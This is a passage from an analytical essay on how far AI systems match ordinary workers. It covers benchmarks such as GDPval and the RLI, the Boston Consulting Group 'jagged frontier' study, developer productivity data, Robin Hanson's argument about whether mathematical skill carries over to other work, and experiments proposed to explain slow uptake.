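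The tests also differ in how much context they supply. A GDPval task comes with the necessary files and full instructions. In APEX-Agents, the model has to find the relevant documents among files about other clients and half-finished projects. New employees more often face the second situation, and they also have to find out what their boss wants. When the context is complete, scores are high. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) tested three models on questions based on business cases, and the best averaged about 88%. The lowest average for any type of work was 70.9%, for identifying business opportunities, which partly involves deciding what matters.

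Clutter alone doesn't make the models fail, however. *ShellBench* (2026) reports that AutomationBench includes misleading records and company rules that a system must follow. Astra scored 69% on a version of AutomationBench run by Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models.

### Whether an ordinary worker would pass

An ordinary worker couldn't pass any of these tests. An accountant would probably score close to zero on the RLI, because she can't do work like animating an advertisement. If Agents' Last Exam had the same number of tasks in each of its 55 fields, a professional who completed every task in her own field and none in the others would score about 2%. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 45.9%, far more than any one person could.

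The accountant can still do all of her own job, while a system that completes nearly half the tasks in many fields might not be able to do all of any job. Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, told The Indian Express that AI will automate some of the tasks in most jobs but not others, and that workers may then have time for "bigger things". Brand and Burnham expect the same even if models get perfect scores on these tests, because someone still has to decide what to delegate and check the result.

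Ng's proposed test, in which a system has to learn a single job, comes closer to the average-worker standard, though it would need to cover every task the job involves over a few months. A high average across occupations can't replace such a test because, as in Kremer's O-ring model, one essential task that the system always gets wrong can spoil the rest of the work.

Scores across occupations provide evidence on whether models can be ranked on a single scale. *OccuBench* (2026), which uses a language model to simulate workplaces, tested 15 models in ten industries. GPT-5.2 had the highest overall score, 79.6%, but scored 67% on commerce tasks, behind Qwen 3.5 Plus at 81%. Claude Opus 4.6 came third overall but scored 53% in commerce. A shop choosing a model by its overall rank would miss these differences. They may partly reflect chance or quirks of the simulation, so a different test of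 commerce tasks would help show whether the same models lead.

### Studies of people working with AI

Tests of finished products don't measure how people use AI systems at work. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied this in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), which popularized the phrase "jagged frontier". They randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work with or without GPT-4. On 18 tasks, such as thinking up and marketing a new shoe, those with GPT-4 completed 12% more of them, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated over 40% better. Consultants who were initially below average improved by 43% and the others by 17%, so GPT-4 narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger consultants.

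The researchers also designed a business problem that GPT-4 would get wrong. The spreadsheet seemed to give one answer, but details in interview notes pointed to another. About 84% of consultants without AI solved it, and those with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to. This shows that skilled professionals can't always tell when a fluent answer is wrong. It doesn't show how often this happens in consulting, since the problem was designed to make GPT-4 fail, and newer models may well solve it.

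Fortune (2026) reported preliminary results in April from an MIT test of 41 language models on more than 11,000 mostly text-based job tasks. The models usually worked at roughly the level of "a disenchanted intern", producing acceptable work that a person would need to improve. Work at that level would meet some employers' standards, though an intern usually gets better at a particular job over the summer.

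More work does not always mean more finished products. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang studied software developers and found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases of software by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. MIT Sloan described their findings in September 2026 in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

The gap between 180% and 30% may arise because coding is only part of the work of a release, even if the extra code was good. Suppose a release takes 100 hours, of which 36 are coding. If coding becomes 2.8 times faster (a 180% increase) and nothing else changes, the coding takes 13 hours and the release takes 77, so the team can put out 30% more releases. This is only one possible explanation, and the missing downloads suggest another problem, that people may have had little use for the additional software.

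In September 2026, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", which could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still decided what to research. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that over half of the system's successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed human help. That figure excludes tasks that failed despite help. How much the help matters also depends on what it was. Granting access to a computer is a small contribution, but pointing out that the experiment tests the wrong thing may be the hardest part of the task.

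### Whether skill at mathematics carries over

In November 2026, the economist Robin Hanson asked on his blog Overcoming Bias what progress in mathematics and coding means for other work. A country could do quite well by teaching its students only mathematics and giving the best ones its most important jobs, because people who learn mathematics easily tend to learn other hard things easily too. But a country that trained its people mainly in mathematics and sold their services as mathematical consultants would not get rich, because the world needs few such consultants and knowing mathematics does not make people much more productive in other professions.

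A high mark in mathematics is a sign that someone can learn accounting, but the mathematics lessons may have done little to make her better at accounting. Hanson suspects that smart people succeed because better brains let them apply the same inherited stock of methods faster and more reliably, not because they know a few general tricks. If he is right, training an AI system on mathematics would add methods to its stock without making it much better at learning other jobs. He therefore expects that even explosive progress in AI mathematics and coding would take decades to spread through most of the economy.

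Hanson's account of human intelligence allows for AI to improve at everything. If people who are good at mathematics tend to be good at other things because they have better brains, then a larger or better-designed network might likewise do better at both mathematics and bookkeeping. He doubts only that more practice at mathematics would have that effect. In the terms of the mutualism model, he thinks the M values from mathematics to most jobs are small.

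OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 allows a rough check. GPT-5.4 Pro, which uses more computing on each question than GPT-5.4, scored 38.0% on FrontierMath Tier 4, against 27.1% for GPT-5.4, but 82.0% on GDPval, against 83.0%. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 4.2 points higher than GPT-5.5 on the mathematics test and 2.6 points lower on GDPval. Extra computing therefore helped with mathematics but not with office work. GDPval may have a ceiling below 100%, though, because judges will sometimes prefer the human's version of a routine document no matter how good the AI system's version is. Of the six models in OpenAI's table, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest on both tests, as a single scale would predict.

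Astra's results are also mixed. It scored far higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 and solved open problems in mathematics that Sol could not. Artificial Analysis also found gains on several work tests, including about 90 points on AA-Briefcase, which simulates projects lasting several weeks. The points work like chess ratings, so judges should prefer Astra's work to Sol's about 63% of the time. On Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval, however, Astra scored about 45 points lower than Sol, so judges should prefer its work only about 44% of the time. Astra took 24 steps per task and Sol took 45, so the lower score may come from doing less work on each task rather than from a loss of ability.

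These comparisons can't measure how much mathematics training helps with other work, because OpenAI trained Astra on many things at once. Only an experiment inside an AI company could. The company would train one copy of a model on a lot of extra mathematics, another on extra bookkeeping, and a third on a mixture of ordinary text, using the same amount of computing for each. It would then test all three on a job none of them had practised, such as planning a hospital's staff rota. If the mathematics copy did much better than the others, Hanson would be wrong about spillovers.

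### Explanations for slow uptake

Hanson supports his argument with labour statistics, which he says show no noticeable rise in total pay for programmers, though economists expect a rise if AI makes programmers much more productive. Whether total pay rises depends on how much more software people buy when it becomes cheaper. If each programmer produces 30% more and customers buy 50% more software, firms need about 15% more programmers. If customers buy only 20% more, firms need about 8% fewer. Total pay could therefore stay flat even if productivity rose a lot.

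One explanation for the small effects is that AI systems lack some abilities that jobs require. When Sun and colleagues classified the failures of Claude Opus 4.7 on their exam, about three quarters came from misunderstanding the task or approaching it wrongly. The model often wrote improvised scripts when a professional would have used specialised software. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) tested models in simulated workplaces. The weaker models failed at basics, and the stronger ones were held back by poor common-sense reasoning.

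Another explanation is that some work is easier to check than other work. A computer can test a proof or a program thousands of times during training, whereas judging a marketing plan takes an expert or months of sales figures. Developers therefore get more training in mathematics and coding for the same money. On this view, AI systems are bad at marketing because nobody has found a cheap way to train them for it, and they might improve quickly if someone did. Sun and colleagues argue that a field tends to progress faster once it has a widely used test with checkable answers, which is one reason they built their own. The rise from 24% to 45.9% would fit that argument, but models also improved generally in those months.

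Their own exam shows a limit of this approach. They rejected tasks with no objectively checkable answer, such as designing a game from scratch, and asked instead for a copy of an existing game. That makes marking fair but removes much of the judgement and novelty from the work. A model could pass the whole exam and still be bad at jobs in which people disagree about what counts as a good result.

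Institutions may also be slow to change. One reader of Hanson's blog imagined using AI to rewrite part of a company's software so that it ran three times faster. The improvement might never reach customers, because colleagues would have to understand and trust the new code before they accepted it. Another reader noted that most firms had not yet gone through a full year of budgets and staff reviews since AI agents became clearly useful to programmers, so they would not have changed their hiring yet even if they meant to.

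Some writers suggest instead that more intelligence adds little in many kinds of work. The economist Noah Smith writes on his blog Noahpinion that talking to Terence Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, but that Tao's advice on where to have lunch would be that of a fairly smart ordinary person. If it is hard to do much better than a thoughtful human at choosing restaurants or predicting elections, a system far ahead of Tao would not transform such work. This would explain why brilliant systems bring only small gains where they already match people, but not why Fable 5 failed on 84% of the freelance projects, which human freelancers had already done well enough.

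The RLI also helps distinguish missing abilities from slow institutions. Its judges look only at the work, and a system can take the test without a manager's approval or any change in a company's habits. Slow institutions therefore can't explain the low score, although they may well be the main obstacle in occupations where GDPval's judges already prefer the AI system's work.

Researchers could test whether institutions or missing abilities limit the gains from AI by comparing new and old firms in the same business that use the same models. New firms can organise their work around AI from the start, so they should gain much more if institutions are the problem. If AI systems lack necessary abilities, both kinds of firm should gain little until better models arrive. Researchers could also follow firms that keep using one model for two years. If their productivity kept rising, that would suggest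 people were slowly learning how to use the model.

To test whether ease of checking matters, researchers could rate many tasks by how easily a computer can mark them and how long they take people, then track several generations of models on all of them. If ease of checking is the main cause, scores should rise fastest on the easily marked tasks, even among tasks that are equally hard for people, and progress in a neglected field should speed up soon after someone builds a good automatic test for it. That test would have to include tasks that developers can't practise on, because otherwise higher scores might show only that models had learned what the marking program accepts.

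Companies that use AI agents may already have the most direct evidence in their records. Each time a person steps in, the company could record whether that person supplied a fact the agent could not have known, corrected a mistake in its reasoning, or gave a permission that only humans may give. OpenAI could do this for its research intern's tasks. If most interventions were permissions, the company could remove many of them by changing its rules, but if most were corrections, it would need a better model.
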